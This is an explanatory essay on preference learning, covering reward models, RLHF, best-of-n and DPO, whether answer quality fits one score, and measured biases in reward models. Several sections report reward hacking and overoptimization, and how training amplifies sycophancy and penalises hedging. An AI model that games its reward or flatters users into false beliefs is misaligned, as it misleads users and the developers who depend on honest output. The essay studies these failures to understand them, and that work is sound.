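# One Overall Score or Several Aspect Scores: How AI Outputs Are Judged in Preference Learning

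## How do human judgements become a single score?

Preference learning methods train AI models on judgements about which of two outputs is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text and follow instructions. According to The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, this stage teaches the model style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference learning usually turns the judgements into an overall score, a single number for each answer, and uses it to train the model. This score has to reflect everything good or bad about the answer, including whether it is true, whether it addresses the whole question and whether anyone would want to read it. The alternative is to keep several aspect scores, each measuring one named quality such as correctness or brevity.

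Developers start from comparisons because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip looked better. In some domains, people found this easier than giving each clip an absolute score. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text. The recipe that later work treats as standard comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT.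 Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The preference pair

The process starts with preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a rater preferred. Raters often produce several pairs at once by ranking a larger set of answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.

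The label keeps very little of what the rater thought. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early interface with an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the developers reduced the results to a binary choice before training. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the label marks the less bad one. Another rater might also disagree. The InstructGPT raters, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to treat a label as one draw from a range of possible verdicts and to model the probability of each.

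### From comparisons to scores

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a positive strength $p$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network more naturally outputs a number that can be negative, so one writes each strength as $e^{r}$ and calls $r$ the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ then gives

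$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A)-r(B)\big).$$

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

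The scores themselves come from a reward model, a model trained on judgements of answers to give any answer a score. It is typically a language model whose last layer has made way for one that outputs a single number. Training takes one pair at a time (in practice, many in parallel), scores both answers, and computes the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{other})\big).$$

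| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Probability of the rater's actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The training algorithm then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability in the middle column, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly has about six times the effect of one that it ranks correctly with a gap of 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression applied to differences between scores.

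Yes-or-no labels can produce score gaps of different sizes because the size depends on how consistently raters choose the same way on similar pairs. If they prefer one kind of answer three times out of four, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, whatever their reasons. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can therefore produce a large gap, even when a dangerous error that half the raters miss produces almost no gap. Raters also make careless mistakes at some constant rate, even on easy pairs, but under the unadjusted formula the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues handled this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random.

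The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, as do scores of 103 and 101, and preference data cannot distinguish the two pairs. Zero therefore has no natural meaning, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting all scores so that the answers written by their own raters averaged zero. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so a 3 for a poem and a 3 for a tax question need not be equally good. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to get the order of answers right. That is enough for picking the best of several candidates, but in reinforcement learning the size of the gaps also affects how much the model changes.

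### Three ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy, seen as a distribution over possible answers) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also contains a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is

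$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve some trust.

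Best-of-n is simpler. The developer draws $n$ answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but the selected answers still follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary answers. The formula for this drift is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000, so each further step away from the starting model takes many more samples than the last. The developer can then train the model on the selected answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling in *Lecture 2*.

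Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the penalised objective above, whose best policy has an exact form: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

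The last term would take a great deal of computation. But it adds the same constant to every score for a given prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting loss on preference pairs uses the policy's own probabilities as the score, and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it without generating new answers. DPO still relies on a single score, as the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", indicates. Objections to reducing quality to one score therefore apply to this hidden score too.

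### When the score rises and quality does not

All three methods search for answers that score well, which can lead to reward hacking. This means raising the measured score without improving what it should measure, or while making it worse. Reward hacking often works through spurious features, which are properties of answers, such as length, that predict preference labels without making an answer better. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* how this differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of its own task, whereas a policy that hacks its reward does learn to score higher, even on new prompts.

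Stiennon and colleagues saw this happen with summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a series of policies under weaker and weaker drift penalties and had people compare the resulting summaries with ones written by humans. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation but less after further optimisation, even though the reward model predicted that they would keep liking them more. Eventually, the model's predictions were the opposite of what people preferred.

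Human comparisons are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels. As the policy was optimised against the smaller models only, its gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the curve was close to $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, so the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls beyond that. More preference data gave better gold scores and less hacking. Surprisingly, the drift penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given distance from the start; its effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their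 settings. Because the gold standard is also a model, it lacks the moods and disagreements of human raters, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where it peaks in a real product.

How far a policy can safely drift depends on how much preference data the score is based on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the attainable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They derived the law for a simplified model, and it fitted closely when they tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

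The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that a developer asks in plain words to score an answer or choose between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) lists scale and explainability as advantages, because a judge can read large numbers of answers and write out its reasons. Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models but are easier to set up. The 2023 study also found that most of its judges favoured whichever answer came first, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some model families favour longer answers and at least one favours shorter ones. Replacing the human with an LLM judge changes whose preferences the score reflects, but the score is still a single number.

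### Two answers about two drugs

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is short and right. It warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, but it does not mention other painkillers or the warning signs of a bleed. Answer B is long and thorough. It explains the interaction, lists alternatives and describes the warning signs, and in the middle it claims that taking the two drugs a few hours apart removes the risk, which is false. On a scale from 0 to 4, a careful rater might give these marks:

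| | Correctness | Completeness | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Answers A and B have the same equal-weight average, so if those averages are used as overall scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If correctness gets three quarters of the weight, A scores 3.5 and B scores 2.5, and the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A. If completeness gets three quarters instead, it predicts that 73% will prefer B. Raters who label preference pairs don't state these weights, so a reward model can only learn whatever mixture of them is implicit in the raters' choices.

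Responses A and B are good in opposite ways, but a developer who sees only that each scored 3 can't recover that difference. The score can also be distorted. A hurried rater may choose B because it looks like more work, and a reward model trained on many such choices will give credit for length itself. It is also unclear what a developer should do with flawed labels, because the dataset holds the same entry for a rater who chose B because she missed its error and for one who saw the error and chose B anyway.

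## Can one number represent everything that makes an answer good?

The equal weights that gave both drug answers a 3 were arbitrary, and a better score might have put the correct answer ahead. Can a single number always do this? Reinforcement learning researchers have argued about a more general version of this question since 2004, when Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward (quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022).

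*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximising a reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. It also argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs between now and later, and attitudes to risk. The reward can come from people, through thumbs-up buttons or surveys, so it works even for goals that nobody can define beyond "I'll know it when I see it". Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, had been blunter in 2015. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, he said after their talk on learning from several rewards that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

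The longer reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), grants that one number can represent a weighted sum. It objects that weighted sums miss some good compromises, that no single number can express certain strict priorities, and that an agent that has received only the sum cannot adapt quickly when the goals change.

### A compromise that no weighting picks

Suppose three answers get marks out of 10 for accuracy and readability, and the overall score gives accuracy a weight of $w$ and readability a weight of $1 - w$.

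| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | Weighted sum | Worse aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unreadable | 10 | 0 | $10w$ | 0 |
| Readable but false | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ | 0 |
| Roughly right, fairly clear | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least a half, so one of the extreme answers always scores 5 or more and the compromise never wins. Yet the compromise is the only answer useful to a reader, and the rule "maximise the worse aspect" selects it. On a graph of the two scores, the compromise lies below the straight line joining the extremes. Changing the weights only changes the slope of the lines of equal weighted score, so it can't make the compromise win. If the compromise scored 6 on both aspects, equal weights would select it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same objection to weighted sums in language model training, and adds that they let a gain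 in helpfulness offset a breach of safety or privacy. Weighted sums are nevertheless the dominant practical workaround when developers train on several rewards, according to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026).

Never producing the compromise is a loss only if each single answer must be acceptable, as it must for someone who asks one question about warfarin and gets one reply. If only the averages count, the developer loses nothing, because a policy that gives each of the extreme answers half the time averages (5,5), which beats the compromise's (4,4) on both aspects. Vamplew and colleagues distinguish these two cases by the order of the calculation. Taking the worse aspect score of each answer and then averaging gives the half-and-half policy a 0, while averaging each aspect first and then taking the worse one gives it a 5.

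When each answer must be acceptable, an easy fix is to use the score of the worse aspect as the overall score. A reward model scores a complete answer, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require that score to be a weighted sum. If raters consistently reject answers with one terrible flaw, an ordinary reward model can learn to do so too. I would therefore count the example as evidence against adding up aspects, not against using an overall score.

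The case where averages count is harder to fix. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when a rule ranks policies by their average results on several rewards, a single reward of the standard kind can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce "maximise the worst average", strict priorities or thresholds. In the example, equal weights give 5 to every mixture of the two extremes, including the policy that always gives the false answer, whereas maximising the worse average requires an even split. RLHF's drift penalty does favour particular mixtures, but it sets the proportions by the starting model's probabilities, which are unrelated to balancing the aspects.

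Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem on combining the preferences of a group. They point out that the problem disappears if the developer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, since some reward will always make it so, provided that the policy does not depend on chance or on the past. They require the reward to match the whole ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to order the imperfect ones correctly.

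### The conditions for a single number

Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly which goals fit the reward hypothesis. They start with preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. A reward for each step, summed over time with some discounting, can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
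|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if nothing ranks one against the other |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is better | A cap on the average rate of harm |
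| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety before everything else |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step | "Give exactly one warning" |

Having many aspects does not by itself prevent an answer's quality from being represented by one number. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, make a similar point about animals, which have to manage hunger, temperature and many other needs. A fixed formula can merge these drives into one number. In their view, using a single number becomes a problem when there are options that nobody can rank against each other, or minimum requirements, such as keeping risk within a survival budget.

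One problem with minimum requirements, such as a cap on average harm, is that they can reverse a company's preference between two models even though neither model has changed. Suppose a company allows at most 1% of answers to be harmful. A very helpful model with a 1.5% rate is over the cap, so the company prefers a less helpful model that gives no harmful answers. Now suppose half of all traffic will go to a third, harmless model whichever of the two the company chooses. Choosing the helpful model would then bring the overall rate to only 0.75%, so the company prefers it. This reversal cannot happen when models are ranked by expected score.

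A single score fails to represent strict priorities for a different reason, and only when chance is involved. Suppose correctness must always come before completeness, and both get whole-number marks from 0 to 4. The score $5 \times \text{correctness} + \text{completeness}$ ranks individual answers correctly, because one extra mark for correctness adds 5 points and completeness can add at most 4. But it can fail when models are compared by their average marks. Suppose one model always gets 3 for correctness and 4 for completeness, while another always gets 0 for completeness but gets 4 for correctness one time in a hundred and 3 otherwise. Under strict priority the second model is better, because its average correctness is 3.01, but the formula gives it 15.05 and the first model 19. Giving correctness a weight above 400 would correct this case, but any fixed weight fails if the improvement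 in correctness is rare enough.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result by Melvin Hausner from the 1950s. If preferences meet the first four conditions except continuity, a list of numbers can represent them, and the first entry where two lists differ decides which is preferred. The paper's "Safety First" condition makes one outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe option. Probably few people want this for ordinary answers, because taken literally it means giving up any amount of usefulness to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. A large finite penalty behaves much the same except at tiny probabilities. For a few catastrophic outputs, though, a developer may well want the strict version.

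### What several rewards add

The last condition in the table matters because most reinforcement learning gives rewards step by step. Suppose the chatbot writes its warfarin answer in two parts and should warn about bleeding exactly once, in either part. Let a warning earn $x$ in the first part and $y$ in the second. An answer with one warning must score higher than an answer with none, so $x$ and $y$ must both be positive. But then an answer with two warnings earns $x+y$, which is more than an answer with one warning earns.

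This is a variant of an example from 2021. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the original by using several rewards and setting a minimum for each. Here, one reward would count the warnings, with a minimum of 1, and another would count them negatively, with a minimum of −1. Only answers with exactly one warning would pass both. Miura proves that this method can always separate acceptable from unacceptable policies if none of them involves chance and the two groups differ in what they actually do. Several rewards can therefore express strictly more than one reward can. However, the proof allows for as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and that number could be impractically large.

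Several rewards still can't express everything. If each reward only has to meet a minimum on average, any mixture of two policies that pass will also pass. A publisher might accept a chatbot that always uses British spelling or one that always uses American spelling, but reject one that picks between them at random for each reader. Minimums on average rewards can't exclude the third chatbot while allowing the first two. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and argues that none both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise.

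Miura's result matters less for single chatbot answers. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions already guarantee a number for each complete history, and that the fifth is needed only when the reward must depend on the latest step alone. An ordinary reward model reads the whole answer, so it can give 1 to answers with one warning and 0 to the rest. The problem could return in a long conversation if the developer scores each reply separately, because the same warning would earn credit each time it was repeated.

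### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity looks like the safest of the five conditions, but a reasonable way of comparing aspects can break it. Take three answers with these marks:

| | Correctness | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a rater prefers whichever answer is better on more aspects. X beats Y on correctness and completeness, Y beats Z on correctness and brevity, and Z beats X on completeness and brevity. A single score would need $r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X)$, which is impossible. If a developer trains a Bradley-Terry model on equal numbers of these three comparisons, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance that either answer in a pair is preferred, even though the rater always chooses the same one.

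The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern for voters in 1785, and it also occurs in measurements of language models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated the metrics of a public benchmark as voters. On its formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length (shorter and faster being better). They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging each model's ranks removes the cycles, but adding a model can then change the order of two others. When they added Llama-2 to the history ranking, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither model's results had changed. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem predicts this kind of problem for any rule that combines rankings without restricting which rankings can occur.

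Majority comparisons don't always produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues prove that they give a consistent order if, for instance, the models can be lined up so that each metric's ranking peaks at a single point and falls with distance from it. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics in one of their tests. A weighted sum of marks also avoids cycles, because it uses the size of each difference, which the majority rule ignores. But somebody has to decide how many marks of brevity are worth one mark of correctness.

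There is less evidence that individual raters have cyclic preferences when they judge chatbot answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that utility scales cannot reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four datasets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 cases each, but the researchers created the cycles by taking existing ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and changing which quality decided the preference from one pair to the next. A rater whose attention shifts in the same way would produce cycles, but the datasets do not measure how often this happens.

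Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's choices among answers if and only if those choices contain no cycle. This result concerns only the order of the answers, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula also restricts the size of each majority. If 73% prefer X to Y and 73% prefer Y to Z, the formula requires that 88% prefer X to Z. Majority choices can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent, and under the paper's model of partly random rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. It also becomes unlikely that any answer beats all the others. If a good answer did, a cycle among poor answers would do little harm.

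One alternative is to drop the score and predict the winner of each pair directly. Two language models play a game in which each tries to produce the preferred answer. When answers X, Y and Z beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the solution is to give each a third of the time. This respects every comparison, but a user who asks once still gets only one of the three, and a majority of aspects favours another answer over it.

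### When to collapse the aspects, and who decides

The best argument for a single score is that a chatbot that shows one answer has to put that answer ahead of the rest, and anyone who can rank a finite set of answers can number them. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so one may reasonably see a score's inability to reproduce a cycle as a merit. Vamplew and colleagues, who criticize the single score, acknowledge that their own method also turns several rewards into one number, though it does so inside the agent, after the agent has received them separately. The two sides still disagree about when to combine the aspects and who sets the weights.

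When a rater chooses between two answers, she weighs their different qualities in her head and gives only an overall preference. She can consider qualities that nobody thought to list, and can see that completeness hardly matters when the advice is dangerous. But her weights stay hidden, as they did with the two drug answers. A developer can instead collect a score for each aspect and combine the scores in the reward model using explicit weights. Training then builds those weights into the policy, so changing them requires training it again.

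Aspect scores can be kept separate until the final choice. With best-of-n, a developer could store every candidate's scores and apply a rule only when selecting the answer to show. A pharmacy's website might reject any answer that scores below 4 on correctness and show the most complete of the rest, which would be answer A in the warfarin example. A brainstorming website could apply a different rule to the same scores. Keeping the scores separate is also the best answer to the objection about changing goals. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that learn good policies for many possible trade-offs at once and can switch almost immediately when priorities change. They concede that this generally takes more computation, and that the extra computation grows with the number of objectives.

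Vamplew and colleagues are also concerned about who chooses between competing goals. The engineers of a self-driving car have to trade travel time against the risk of injury, but they note that most engineers are not experts in ethics or law and may not be responsible for the car's use. They want the people who are responsible to see the available trade-offs and choose among them, whereas with preference pairs the raters make that choice.

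## What do overall preference votes reward besides quality?

Raters can also prefer an answer for reasons they would not defend as merits. Length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train language models with 7 billion parameters, some with ordinary reward models and others with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. LLM judges then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with human votes on the answers, the model trained with the reward model won 58% of comparisons and the one trained on length alone won 56%. Rewarding length alone therefore achieved most of the gain from preference training on this dataset.

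Singhal and colleagues traced the effect from the labels to the finished policy on three datasets. People labelled the pairs in WebGPT, upvotes supplied the labels in Stack Exchange, and a language model wrote deliberately better and worse answers for RLCD. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
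| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains among answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from writing longer answers. Length explains less of the increase on Stack Exchange, possibly because answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began.

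### Five recent reward models

Reward models have improved since 2023, and not all of the newer ones favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model, DeBERTa, and four newer ones that do well on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It measured length bias with school maths problems, because a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is wordy or not.

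DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was the shorter version, but usually picked the correct answer when it was wordy, so its apparent skill came from length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored the wrong answer higher more often when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

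Fein and colleagues found that all five models penalised doubt when "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" was put in front of some answers. Every model tended to score a wrong answer lower with the hedge, even though it should score higher because a hedged mistake misleads people less. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores encourages a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

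The researchers also tested for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added an answer suggested by the user. Ideally, the model would favour the suggested answer every time it was correct and never when it was wrong.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is right | Sides with a user who is wrong |
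|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | over 99% | 58% |

The last model sided with mistaken users more often than not, on questions that it got right when nobody made a suggestion.

Two further biases were new to the literature on reward models. The first was a position bias in multiple-choice questions, where results varied by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct option stood in the list. The second was a bias for or against the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for individual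 language models. A model in training could therefore gain or lose reward by writing like a particular language model. Most of the tests used questions with checkable answers, so they are weaker evidence about how reward models judge essays or personal advice.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but training more than doubled the length of the answers. Two stages contributed to this increase.

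The first is the training of the reward model. The 55.7% figure measures how well length predicts the votes, whereas the correlation of 0.72 measures how closely the scores follow length. If length is the main pattern a reward model learns, its scores will vary mostly with length, even if length only weakly predicts the votes. Singhal and colleagues found signs of this. Their WebGPT reward model matched only 61.5% of held-out votes. The reward models gave almost equal scores to the two answers in most training pairs. When the scores differed sharply, the longer answer usually scored higher, including when the label favoured the shorter one.

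The second stage is optimisation. Suppose the starting model gives long and short answers equally often, and raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. The best policy under the drift penalty weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so setting $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of a long answer by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, and 92% of the policy's answers are long. Training amplifies the preference because it maximises the score rather than matching the proportions in the votes.

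Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. Take any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that have it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among those answers and $m_0$ the average among the rest. Ideal training then changes the share by

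$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

The property becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The change is small if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, unless the score gap is very large. Best-of-n has a similar effect, since it favours whatever is common among the highest-scoring answers.

The proof shows that sycophancy doesn't always grow when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while a tenth, which grovels, beats it only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons, yet the agreeing answers' average score is slightly below the correction's, because the one large loss lowers the average more than the nine narrow wins raise it. Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement a little rarer, but stronger optimisation would make it more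 common, because the policy can stop giving the grovelling answer and keep giving the other nine.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of a set of prompts in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 128 answers, half endorsing the mistake and half correcting it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ made sycophancy more common on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

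Shapira and colleagues also suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

### People and models judging the same edits

Skewed labels don't prove that people like a feature, because long or technical answers may also be better in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by editing answers to vary five features common in language models' writing: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites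 with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

For each feature, people judged 100 such pairs, with three people to a pair. Four reward models and three LLM judges assessed the same kinds of pairs. On average, the models disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. The results differed greatly between features:

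- Reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
- On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.
- When a user expressed an opinion, people chose the flattering answer about half the time. Reward models did much the same, but LLM judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

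On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the exaggerated version (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to favor it (+0.36).

The reward models' training data offers a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon in ordinary answers may accompany real expertise, which would earn the votes. In the edited pairs, the jargon came without expertise, so people had less reason to like it, but the reward models still scored it favorably. Another possibility, Bharadwaj and colleagues note, is that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. Their study covers only single questions in English, with a small sample of 100 pairs per feature.

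### Finding the features without guessing them first

All of these studies tested features the researchers had thought of in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead searched preference data for whatever features it contained. Their method has three steps.

1. **Find the differences.** An existing model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a numerical description of how they differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these descriptions from just 32 features, using about four for each pair. Because it can use so few at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring contrast, such as more emojis in one answer than in the other. The autoencoder does not use the preference labels.
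2. **Put them into words.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not match it.
3. **Relate them to the votes.** A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

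The first two steps show which preferences a dataset can measure, since votes can't reveal a preference for something that never differs within a pair. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed much more in content.

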